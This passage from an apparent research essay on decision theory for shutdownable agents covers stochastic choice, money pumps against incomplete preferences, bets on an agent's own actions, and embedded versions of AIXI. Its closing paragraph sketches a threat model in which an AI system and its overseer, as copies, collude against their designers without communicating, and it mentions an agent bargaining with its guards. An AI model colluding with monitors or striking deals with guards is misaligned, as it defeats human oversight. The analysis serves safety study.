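Thornley and co-authors tested part of the idea in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained small agents to collect coins in grid worlds, and reduced the reward for a given run length each time an agent chose it again. If each earlier choice cuts the reward by 10%, an agent that has chosen a long run three times and a short run once gets 73% of the normal reward for another long run and 90% for another short one. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively within each length. These experiments show that agents can be trained to do this in small worlds, but not that a capable planner would keep doing it once it understood what the button does.

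### Whether a trader can exploit the gap

The usual argument for completeness is that a trader can exploit an agent without it, as in Kreps's example with beer and wine. The POST robot is vulnerable in the same way:

1. The robot is due to have a long day with 15 units of dust. A trader offers to swap this for a short day with 8. The robot has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers to swap the short day for a long day with 14. The robot again has no preference, so it may accept.

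After two permissible trades, the robot has 14 units on a long day when it could have had 15.

The first reply is that the robot may accept these trades but doesn't have to. Deciding each trade by coin toss reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the robot still ends up with the worse day a quarter of the time.

A better reply is to let the robot remember its past choices. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay Thornley co-wrote, recommends never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the robot that gave up 15 units refuses the long day with 14. Sami Petersen developed a formal version of the policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) and showed that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

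In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. At the second trade, the robot can choose a short day with 8 units or a long day with 14, whatever it held earlier. But under the policy, its choice depends on whether it once had 15. Pessimistic agents face a similar choice between keeping to a plan and ignoring the past.

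Anyone who finds Gustafsson's principle compelling should accept completeness. But the loss of one unit doesn't establish the principle, since the robot with a memory always avoids that loss. The robot's policy has a side effect that matters for shutdown. After giving up 15 units, the robot refuses 14 and keeps the short day, as if it preferred shutdown to that particular long day. Petersen calls this effect "trammelling" and argues that it stays limited.

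John Wentworth and David Lorell raise another objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one member wants more dust in the kitchen and the other wants more in the hall. The hall member vetoes an offer of 5 more units in the kitchen and 1 fewer in the hall, and the kitchen member vetoes the reverse. Both offers together would give each room 4 more units. The members gain by agreeing in advance to accept both, and Wentworth and Lorell expect such agreements to make the agent's preferences more complete.

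An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start takes both offers anyway, because the pair is better by both standards. If policies can involve random choices, any policy that no other policy beats by every standard maximises some weighted sum of the standards. In a single decision problem, a careful agent with incomplete preferences therefore acts like an agent with complete ones. The weights can differ in the next problem, so its preferences as a whole can remain incomplete. Exploitation arguments give such an agent a reason to plan ahead, but they don't require it to adopt a single utility function for every problem.

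### Bets on one's own actions

All these agents can affect the machinery that runs them, but the axioms describe an agent that stands outside its environment. Sunehag and Hutter's agent accepts or rejects bets whose outcomes don't depend on its choice. That assumption is reasonable for a bet about a gate that someone has already shut, but it fails for bets on what the agent itself will do.

Suppose the robot prefers the middle of the room to the edge by 0.2. If someone offers it a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if it goes to the edge, the robot should buy the ticket and go to the edge, for a net gain of 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the ticket instead pays 1 if it stays in the middle, the robot should buy it and stay, for a gain of 0.4. But the two tickets together cost 1.2 and pay 1, so the robot should refuse the pair.

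Each bet is acceptable but their sum isn't, which violates closure even though the robot has made no mistake. Its betting odds don't reveal a probability of going to the edge, because it can decide where to go after seeing the bet. For this kind of reason, the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options.

An agent inside its environment may still need probabilities for its own actions. Other agents predict what it will do, and their predictions affect its results. Its body and computer obey the same laws as everything else, so an accurate model of the world would also predict the agent. But if the robot becomes certain that it will stay in the middle, it assigns probability zero to going to the edge, and the axioms then constrain almost nothing about what it expects to find there. This certainty could keep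 it away from the edge permanently, much as a dogmatic prior would.

### AIXI as part of the world

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses, so the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate doesn't apply. AIXI also assumes that its later actions will come from the same ideal calculation whatever happens to its hardware. It can predict that its observations will stop, but it can't represent damage that makes it choose badly from then on.

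One possible repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter proved that failures critics had attributed to AIXI do occur in this variant. A basic obstacle is that the variant's own choices are harder to compute than the hypotheses on its list, so the list may still lack a true hypothesis about the variant itself.

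*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a more thorough reconstruction. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent's own policy. The agent predicts both its observations and its actions, and learns about itself from what it does. These predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The framework uses a reflective oracle, the same hypothetical device that Kim and Lee need, to meet this condition while including all computable universes.

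Universes with similar agents in them tend to have shorter descriptions, because one program can serve for several agents. A preference for short programs therefore leads an embedded agent to expect that agents like itself will act as it does. This changes its behaviour in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
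|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that treats the other's choice as fixed gains by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects, so two such agents both defect and get 1 each. If an embedded agent assigns probability s to its twin making the same choice, its expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 5 − 4s for defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies that are certain they will make the same choice therefore cooperate and get 3 each.

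Sunehag and Hutter's axioms allow both kinds of agent, as they do in Newcomb's problem. The framework's main result is that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with other agents' behaviour.

Such reasoning could make AI systems safer or more dangerous. It would help them keep agreements with one another and perhaps with people. It would also help a system and its overseer cooperate against their designers, if the two were copies and both gained from it. Cohen's advanced agent has to offer its guards a deal, but copies that reason this way could reach the same outcome without communicating.
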